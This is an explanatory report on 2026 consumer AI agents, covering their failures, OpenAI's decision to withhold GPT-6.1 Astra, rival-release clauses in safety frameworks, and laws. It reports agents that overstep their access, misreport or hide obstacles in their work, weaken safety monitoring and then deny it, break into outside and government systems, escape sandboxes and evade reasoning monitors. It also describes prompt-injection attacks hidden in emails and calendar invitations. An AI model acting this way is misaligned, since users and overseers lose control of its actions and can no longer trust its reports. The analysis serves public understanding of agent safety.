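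The Signal case is better established. Muse reminded an employee to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had default permission to read push notifications on Android phones. Meta disputes this and says Android users must opt in before any app can read their notifications.

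Paul then worked with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test whether Muse could do what the employee described. Muse read Signal messages on an Android phone and on a Mac, using permissions the tester had granted during setup. The same requests failed on an iPhone. Muse didn't break Signal's encryption, which protects a message as it travels between phones but not once the recipient's phone displays it.

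The tests confirm the access, but they don't show what the employee saw when she installed Muse. Meta may be right that she agreed to something. Someone who taps through a list of permissions on the first day may not realise that notifications contain the text of private messages, and may have forgotten the list two months later. Meta says Mac users have to allow accessibility and screen recording, then confirm this in the settings, but even several steps may not tell them what they are sharing. The employee's sister, who had written on a service known for its privacy, had no say in whether Muse got this access.

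Meta must have known that Muse could read notifications, because it designed the setup that asks for access to them. It may not have expected Muse to bring up a private message from them without being asked. Muse still had this access when Reuters ran its tests, and Meta described the examples in the report as "isolated incidents".

Two other complaints arose around the time of the keyboard sale and the Reuters investigation. In September, *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) described how contractors had quietly placed some of the calls that people made through Muse. Meta's staff had raised privacy concerns about the calls. Meta itself had decided to use contractors, so this was not really a problem for customers to discover. In October, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) reported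 that sensitive Muse chat logs were open to the public and could be found without hacking skills.

Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that each person stays in control and decides how much access Muse gets. Robb did make that decision, and perhaps the Signal user did too, but neither understood it. Mark Zuckerberg has argued against industry-wide safety standards, saying that companies already want to earn consumers' trust and avoid legal risks. But Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does, which weakens the legal incentive.

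Some other companies have responded by shutting agents out. Ma reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank wouldn't let agents into customers' accounts. A ban like that applies equally to agents from careful and careless companies. If one company's failures get every company's agents banned, each company has less to gain from delaying a release to finish its tests.

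### Failures of OpenAI's, Google's and Apple's products

In February 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released Operator, Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked it to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for about $31, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. OpenAI acknowledged that Operator should have asked. The company had reason to expect such failures, because it had reported in Operator's system card at launch that the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the test cases where it should have.

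OpenAI also knew about prompt injection, the main weakness of its Atlas browser. Researchers demonstrated such attacks within days of the launch in October 2025, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, wrote that week that the problem remained unsolved. The demonstrations harmed no customers. In December OpenAI gave the browser's agent a model trained against a new group of attacks, but OpenAI had found those attacks with its own automated attacker, which it could have run before the launch.

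ChatGPT's Deep Research, OpenAI's counterpart to the Gemini feature of the same name, is a better example of learning after release. In June 2025 the security company Radware told OpenAI that a hidden instruction in an email could make Deep Research leak private information from a connected Gmail account. The general danger was already known, but Radware found that the data left from OpenAI's own servers, where a customer's security software couldn't detect the leak. OpenAI fixed the flaw in about seven weeks. Radware reported a related flaw in September, and OpenAI took until December to fix it.

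Google also fixed a flaw in its Gemini assistant, and researchers later found another of the same kind. In February 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair told the company that hidden text in a calendar invitation could make Gemini misuse its access to other apps. In a demonstration, it opened the shutters and switched on the boiler in a flat. Google added protections before the three researchers published their work that August, and said that no criminals had used the method. In January 2026 the security company Miggo showed that a calendar invitation could still make Gemini reveal details of private meetings, and Google fixed that flaw too.

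Apple's clearest failure came from a feature that summarised notifications but could not take actions. In December 2024 it showed a false report, attributed to the BBC, that a man accused of murder had shot himself. The BBC complained, and Apple first promised clearer labels, then suspended summaries for news apps about six weeks after the complaint. Apple had labelled the feature as a test version, and language models were already well known to invent things. The error harmed the BBC and the accused man, neither of whom had chosen to use the feature.

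Much less is public about how the current agents have failed. The most specific complaint about dots is from the MacStories reviewer, who said scheduled tasks failed too often. Google concedes that Tasks makes mistakes, but no collection of internal complaints like Muse's has become public. There are few reports of Siri AI taking harmful actions, as expected given that it still can't do much in other companies' apps.

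Dots may look safer than Muse partly because it is better designed, since OpenAI tested it extensively and auto-review checks risky actions. Another possible reason is that OpenAI started with people on expensive plans, who are fewer and perhaps more forgiving. Free users of Tasks have had less than three weeks to run into trouble with its new powers. More is also known about Muse because of the leaked posts. Without them, the case against it would rest mainly on Robb, a columnist and a few other complaints, so Google's or OpenAI's agent could have as many faults and still look much safer.

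A popular agent can produce more failures in total than a less safe one with few users, so Muse's longer list of failures doesn't prove that it fails more often.

### OpenAI's incident reports

OpenAI has disclosed far more about agents in testing and internal use than about failures of the agents it sells. Fortune reported that by 16 October 2026 the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June.

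The best-known incident is the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), two models built for cybersecurity work broke in while trying to cheat on a benchmark. In October, ABC News reported two more recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

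OpenAI handled one incident especially badly. In June, one of its models got into four Australian government systems, including a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's notice arrived nearly three months later, as a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Until then, the people running the systems had no warning from OpenAI to look for damage or close the gap. Information Age reported that Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

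Other companies have also had trouble with their agents. Fortune reports that a Meta model exploited a security flaw after Irregular, an outside testing company, accidentally gave it access to the internet. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* describes another Meta agent that acted without approval, exposing company and user data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. Meta said that nobody had mishandled user data as a result.

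These cases are weak evidence of how often dots or Muse will harm a customer, because companies often give a model under test harder tasks and fewer restrictions than a product has, and some of these models had been assigned to break into computers. The Medicare case is relevant to consumer agents in one respect, because the argument for early release depends on a company telling the people its agent affects, and OpenAI took almost three months to tell a government.

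### Discoveries and accepted risks

| Failure | Known before launch? | Who brought it to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse: the seller's address | Overstepping known; users' reading of "Allow Always" perhaps new | The seller | Meta promised clearer wording |
| Muse: unrequested messages | Hallucination known; the trigger apparently new | Employees | Done by mid-November, according to Meta |
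| Muse: Signal messages | Access known; unprompted use perhaps new | Employees, then Reuters | Access still worked in Reuters' tests |
| Operator: the eggs | Yes | A journalist | No date published |
| Atlas: prompt injection | Yes | Researchers and OpenAI | Major update after two months; unsolved |
| Deep Research: email leak | General danger known; this route new | Radware | About seven weeks |
| Gemini: calendar invitations | General danger known; this route new | Researchers | Within six months; a related flaw followed |
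| Apple's false news summaries | Yes | The BBC | Suspended after about six weeks |

The problems that followed these releases all came from kinds of risk that the companies already knew about and had accepted at launch. They included Operator's missed confirmation, Atlas's weakness to hidden instructions and Apple's false summaries. When Meta launched Muse, it also knew that the agent might go beyond what its user wanted, and its employees were still reporting this problem that week.

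The new findings were details, such as the prompts that led Muse to invent bank balances and the route by which Deep Research could leak an email. Companies need such details to repair faults. But employees and security researchers found most of them, and a company can recruit both for a trial before it sells an agent. The evidence therefore supports long trials with outsiders more strongly than early release to the public.

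Of the cases in the table, Robb's comes closest to showing a company learning from an ordinary customer's experience, but he had an audience. Singleton contacted him within days of his post. If the consultant's agent sent her address to a stranger, she might get an automatic reply from customer support, and the company might never count her case.

A company can accept a known risk without being reckless. Operator's mistake with the eggs cost Fowler $31, and OpenAI could have refunded every such mistake in the agent's first month. Releasing Muse is harder to defend, because Meta offered it free to the whole United States the same week an employee reported that it had exposed someone's private photos. The five-month delay shows that Meta was willing to wait for some repairs, but the posts don't show whether fear of OpenAI or Google made it unwilling to wait for the rest.

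## Whether one company can slow down without losing its place

On 28 September 2026, twenty days after Meta released Muse, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) calls this a rare case of a major developer dropping a release because of safety concerns. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its biggest event of the year, while Muse was growing quickly, so it is a good test of whether a company under pressure can still wait.

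### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. But it was better than Astra at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

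Both faults are more serious in a cross-app agent than in a chatbot. If the consultant's agent fails to exchange her train ticket but reports that it succeeded, she may not find out until she reaches the station. She can't watch every step, so she relies on the agent's report. If the agent exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, she loses her best chance of noticing.

The model's faults were also hard to separate from what made it useful. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Jain describing a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness" when a model meets an obstacle. An agent has to persist past error messages to be useful, but the same persistence may lead it to bypass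 a deliberate restriction. Companies compete on how much their agents can finish unaided, so they have a commercial reason to train for persistence, even though it caused the trouble here.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. Three days earlier it had paused training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that agents found developer keys and used them to collect public data from the Department of Education. Another agent took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. If OpenAI had then released a model it knew to be more deceptive, the next incident would have been very hard to explain. In the two-company game, waiting is the better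 choice once early release does a company more harm than the business it wins is worth, and that week the harm would have been unusually large.

### The model that OpenAI used instead

The day after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI launched dots, an always-on AI agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman didn't mention the withheld model in the keynote. In a question-and-answer session afterwards, he said that OpenAI was investing more in the safety, security and monitoring of agents, according to AsiaOne's *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's executives also stressed to users that dots would run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company considers much better aligned than GPT-6.1 Astra.

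OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, was still new when the company cancelled its upgrade, GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only the week before. OpenAI still released GPT-6.1 Sol at the conference and kept everything else it had planned to show.

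The substitute, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a test that OpenAI built after the break-in at Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But on the day OpenAI withheld the newer model, the UK's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes how GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to know that it was in a simulation, though it also attacked targets it had described as real.

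GPT-6 Astra was safer than its successor by OpenAI's measures, but it was not safe in every setting. OpenAI compared the two and declined to replace the model already on sale with a less safe one. That rule is useful, but a company that follows it can still sell a faulty model if the previous one was no better.

The decision shows restraint, because a company that cared only about capability would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October. But OpenAI had another model that could run dots, so the decision is much weaker evidence of what it would do without a substitute. Without one, OpenAI would have had to choose between launching an agent it distrusted and having no competitor to Muse at a conference announced five months earlier.

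### What the wait cost OpenAI

Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models, and Jackson expected the loss of a model just before the conference to hurt. But such promises are easy to make, and nobody has published figures for how many customers left. Jackson also points to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. That could make a company more reluctant either to announce a delay or to release a model that might cause another incident.

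OpenAI lost little time by withholding the model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the withheld model would have appeared in October. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 by then, but OpenAI wasn't behind it on every measure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) gives OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks with many steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, and 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. A company that had lost its place wouldn't have produced figures like these, although OpenAI chose which comparisons to publish, and Fable's results left out nine tasks that a fallback model had handled.

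OpenAI had planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra, so it didn't lose all of its work on Astra. A company loses less by withholding a model when it can reuse most of it in the next one. It would lose far more by cancelling a whole generation of models.

It is less clear how much the extra weeks improved safety. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one clear benefit. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received access on 26 October and found that an early version rarely refused certain dangerous requests when OpenAI's separate filters were off. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused all of them. SecureBio got access 22 days before the release, about as much time as METR had for o3, so the withheld model hadn't led OpenAI to give this outside tester an unusually long time.

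The new model is a partial success on the behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. In the train task, an agent might report that the meeting is now on Friday but omit that the train company rejected the exchange. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading and the work more demanding, equal scores mean that safety is falling behind.

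These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't measure how much OpenAI improved on the model it withheld. They still indicate that OpenAI found a milder form of dishonest reporting acceptable in November. OpenAI also widened access faster than before. It had first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, but *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was available to Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users on the first day.

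OpenAI's pauses in training are weaker evidence that it would limit what it offers customers. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, and *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that it moved resources to safety. It paused training again in September after another escape, in which an agent used a gap in a sandbox's network filter to reach an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (北京商报, 2026), a Beijing newspaper report, says that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and that the pause didn't affect ChatGPT or the services OpenAI sells to developers. Pauses like these may delay future products, but customers lose nothing at the time, so they have no reason to leave.

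### What Apple lost by being late

Apple's customers waited more than two years for the Siri it had promised. If delay alone made a company lose its place, Apple should have suffered far more than OpenAI did in seven weeks.

Apple lost senior AI staff during the delay. Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's AI models, left for Meta in July 2025 for a pay package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million, and several colleagues followed. John Giannandrea, the head of AI, had lost control of Siri that spring, and in December Apple announced that he would retire. The delay probably contributed to these departures, but Meta was also offering high pay to recruit from companies that weren't late, including OpenAI.

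Shareholders sued Apple in June 2025, accusing it of misleading them about how long the new Siri would take. Customers had already sued over its advertising. The suits arose more from Apple's early promise than from its delay, since the plaintiffs would have had little to complain about if it had said nothing in 2024. Even a payment of $1 billion would be less than one day's sales for Apple, whose revenue was about $416 billion in the year to September 2025.

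Apple's sales held up without the improved Siri, and there was no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. In the last quarter of 2025, when the new Siri was still missing, Apple took in a record $85.3 billion from iPhones, 23% more than a year before. It counted 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026, up from 2.35 billion a year earlier. The delay may still have reduced sales, since the iPhone 17 was popular for other reasons and might have sold even better with a good assistant. Tim Cook, then chief executive, had said in January 2025 that iPhone sales were doing better in countries where Apple's AI features were available.

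Apple's control of the iPhone protected its position. A dissatisfied owner could install ChatGPT, keep the iPhone and go on paying Apple for storage and apps. Apple could also buy access to AI models it lacked. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model to run Siri, roughly 0.25% of Apple's revenue.

The protection may weaken as agents improve. If people come to give most of their instructions to a dot, they will care less about which phone it runs on, and Apple will have lost a customer habit that is hard to win back. The loss would appear in phone sales only years later.

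OpenAI and Apple could each delay an agent because people could keep using OpenAI's earlier model and Apple's phones in the meantime. A start-up whose only product is an agent may run out of investors' money during a delay that Apple would hardly notice. The companies with the fewest staff to test an agent may therefore also be the least able to postpone it.

### What safety frameworks allow when a rival is careless

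The leading companies' safety frameworks partly anticipate that a careful company's rivals may not be careful. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Even then, OpenAI must "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support its claim that they are. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that Astra might reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking ability.

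The 2025 text of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is looser than OpenAI's policy. It recommends some protections for the whole industry, since they do little good unless everyone adopts them, and says Google's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. It doesn't include OpenAI's condition of keeping its safeguards stronger than those of the careless company.

Anthropic's policy once had a clause much like OpenAI's. It allowed lower safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks all developers should do. It dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its own safeguards weren't ready, arguing that if careful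 developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace.

The case for such clauses is clearest for deliberate misuse. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 60% of attempts to get help with a cyberattack. A criminal who can choose will go to the third company, so the first company's stricter safeguards prevent little harm. They may also refuse legitimate work and drive honest customers to the third company. A rigid promise could also push the most careful developer out of the market, leaving nobody to set an example for its rivals.

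But if the first two companies cut their safeguards to 65%, both will still be more protective than the third, as OpenAI's condition requires. One careless company will have lowered the standard at the other two. If a government then shuts the third company down, the criminal can go to either of the others and will have a much better chance of succeeding than before the cuts. Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without seeing all of them, and it has a commercial interest in finding that they aren't.

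The argument from misuse mostly fails for consumer agents. A criminal may need only one careless company, but accidents add up across companies. If Muse sends one seller's address to a stranger, it is no less harmful for a dot to do the same to another seller. A careful company prevents its own agent's accidents whatever its rivals do. The reasoning behind the rival-release clauses would not justify weakening approval prompts because a competitor's are weak.

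### Laws that could make waiting cheaper

A company is more likely to wait if releasing a faulty agent would hurt it more, or if its rivals have to wait too. Several laws and official inquiries could have that effect, but the laws with the most detailed safety duties mostly cover frontier models (the most powerful ones) rather than the agents that companies build on them.

| Measure | What it covers | Does it reach consumer agents? |
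|---|---|---|
| EU product liability | Injury and damage from defective products, including software | Yes, but not most financial losses |
| California's AB 316 | Lawsuits over harm caused by AI | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | Only through the model underneath |
| New York's RAISE Act | Severe risks from frontier models | Only through the model underneath |
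| EU AI Act | Powerful models; disclosure that a system is an AI | Partly |
| Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Yes |
| Financial regulators | Banks and brokers that use or admit agents | Yes, but mainly through those firms |

Liability most directly changes the payoffs in the two-company game, where both companies would wait if each had to pay for the harm to third parties. Under the EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, an injured person doesn't have to prove that a software maker was negligent, only that the product was defective and caused the damage. The directive covers injury, damaged property and the loss of private data files. It doesn't cover money lost when an agent buys the wrong ticket, or a leaked address that leads to no injury, so most of what has gone wrong with consumer agents so far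 wouldn't be covered.

In the United States, people harmed by an agent usually have to rely on older rules about negligence and contracts, and agents' makers can use their terms of service to limit what they owe users. Those terms don't bind a client or a Marketplace buyer who never accepted them. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI acted autonomously. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar defence in 2024, when Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about fares. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger about C$800. Few people will spend weeks pursuing a company over the price of a ticket, so liability is weak for small harms, though lawsuits on behalf of many users could change that.

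SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a similar revenue threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Muse's disclosure of Matt Robb's address falls far below that threshold, and neither law would require Meta to report it.

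SB 53 also lets California fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published framework. This gives companies' promises some legal force, but a company can avoid fines by promising less. A company that lowers its safeguards under a rival-release clause, and meets the clause's conditions, has not broken its framework. The fines are small for companies of this size, so embarrassment is probably the stronger deterrent.

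A reporting rule for consumer agents could follow these laws but set a lower threshold. It might cover any unauthorised payment, message or disclosure, and require companies to state how many tasks their agents had completed. If every company had to report on the same terms, none would risk looking less safe than its rivals merely because it disclosed more.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of powerful models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. Its separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, don't normally cover a shopping or travel agent. But since August 2026 the Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act doesn't apply in Canada, where Usman lived, but under such a rule he should have learned that software was answering his questions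 about the keyboard.

The Federal Trade Commission can already act against consumer agents under existing law. It can challenge a practice as deceptive if a company misleads customers in a way that matters to them, and as unfair if it causes substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. In October 2026 the commission confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that it also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month. The commission could examine designs such as an "Allow Always" approval option. However, an inquiry takes a long time and may end without a case, and the commission usually can't fine a company for a first offence under its general powers. It can demand changes that bind the company for years, which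 may worry a company more than a fine.

Financial regulators have so far mostly given warnings. In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, warned them that AI agents might act beyond what a user intended and make decisions that could be hard to trace. Brokers have to take such warnings seriously, but OpenAI and Google don't answer to that regulator for a dot or for Tasks. American payment rules limit what customers lose when a thief moves money from their accounts, but generally not when a customer gave someone access and that person misused it. Those rules weren't written for an agent that follows a stranger's hidden instruction, so a customer can't be sure who would bear the loss. If banks had to refund such payments, they would have a strong reason to admit only agents whose makers could show good safety records.

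### Shared standards for payments and identity

Companies have moved faster on technical standards for agents than lawmakers have on rules for them. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol with dozens of partners in September 2025. It uses "mandates", digitally signed records of what a user has authorised. The consultant could sign a mandate for one ticket to Manchester on Friday morning for no more than £60. Her agent would show it to the train company, which would sign its offer, and the bank could check that the payment matched both. If she is present at the time of purchase, she also signs the final basket.

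OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published a rival standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, in the same month. It gives a shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Either approach would stop a hidden instruction from making the agent spend the consultant's train money on a laptop for a stranger. A signed record would also help customers work out which company was at fault for a wrong booking.

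Identity standards let an agent prove to a website which company runs it. ChatGPT agent, for example, attaches a digital signature to its web requests, and Visa has published a method for shops to tell approved shopping agents from hostile bots. Websites could then admit only agents with good records, instead of banning all agents. That would give a careful company a reward it doesn't get now for its extra testing.

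All of this applies to consumer agents, but it is voluntary and covers only part of what they do. A mandate can limit a payment to £60, but it can't show whether the client should see a remark about fees. Companies also compete to have their own standard adopted. If OpenAI's standard works best with ChatGPT and Google's with Gemini, a shop may have to support both, and small shops may support neither.

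### Calls to slow down and the limits on agreements

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic called for slower development of powerful AI, which neither could bring about alone. Anthropic did, however, transfer about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after its own models escaped from test environments, 北京商报 reports.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. He had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety, but he told reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. On 29 September the leaders of six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with Trump to "self-police". They agreed to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the auditors'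 reports. The accord might catch a company that ignores its own tests, but it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a product. AP's report names nobody from Google, Apple or Meta among those at the White House, though *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) mentions several other industry leaders there.

Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra but that no private company should make such decisions. Jackson argues that Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI are trying to catch up and have huge incentives to ignore safety concerns and release their latest models. A government that assessed every company's models before release would remove the advantage of releasing an unsafe one first. It would also need staff able to judge the models, and if it wrongly blocked a model, everyone would lose a useful product.

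Without a government rule, the companies could try to agree among themselves to slow down, but competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to release no new agent before June, a court could treat this as three rivals limiting what customers can buy, whatever their reasons. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors can't justify such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that the society should take that argument to Congress.

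Regulators have reason to be suspicious when rivals agree on how careful to be. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning exhaust gases beyond what the law required. An agreement among AI companies to test agents for four weeks could likewise become an agreement not to test them any longer than that.

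The law still allows companies to warn each other about a new prompt injection attack, write technical standards through an open process, and jointly ask Congress for a rule that binds them all. Each can also delay a product on its own, as OpenAI did. An agreement on minimum safety tests would be easier to defend than an agreement on a launch date, especially if each company could release its agent as soon as it passed the tests or choose to keep testing.
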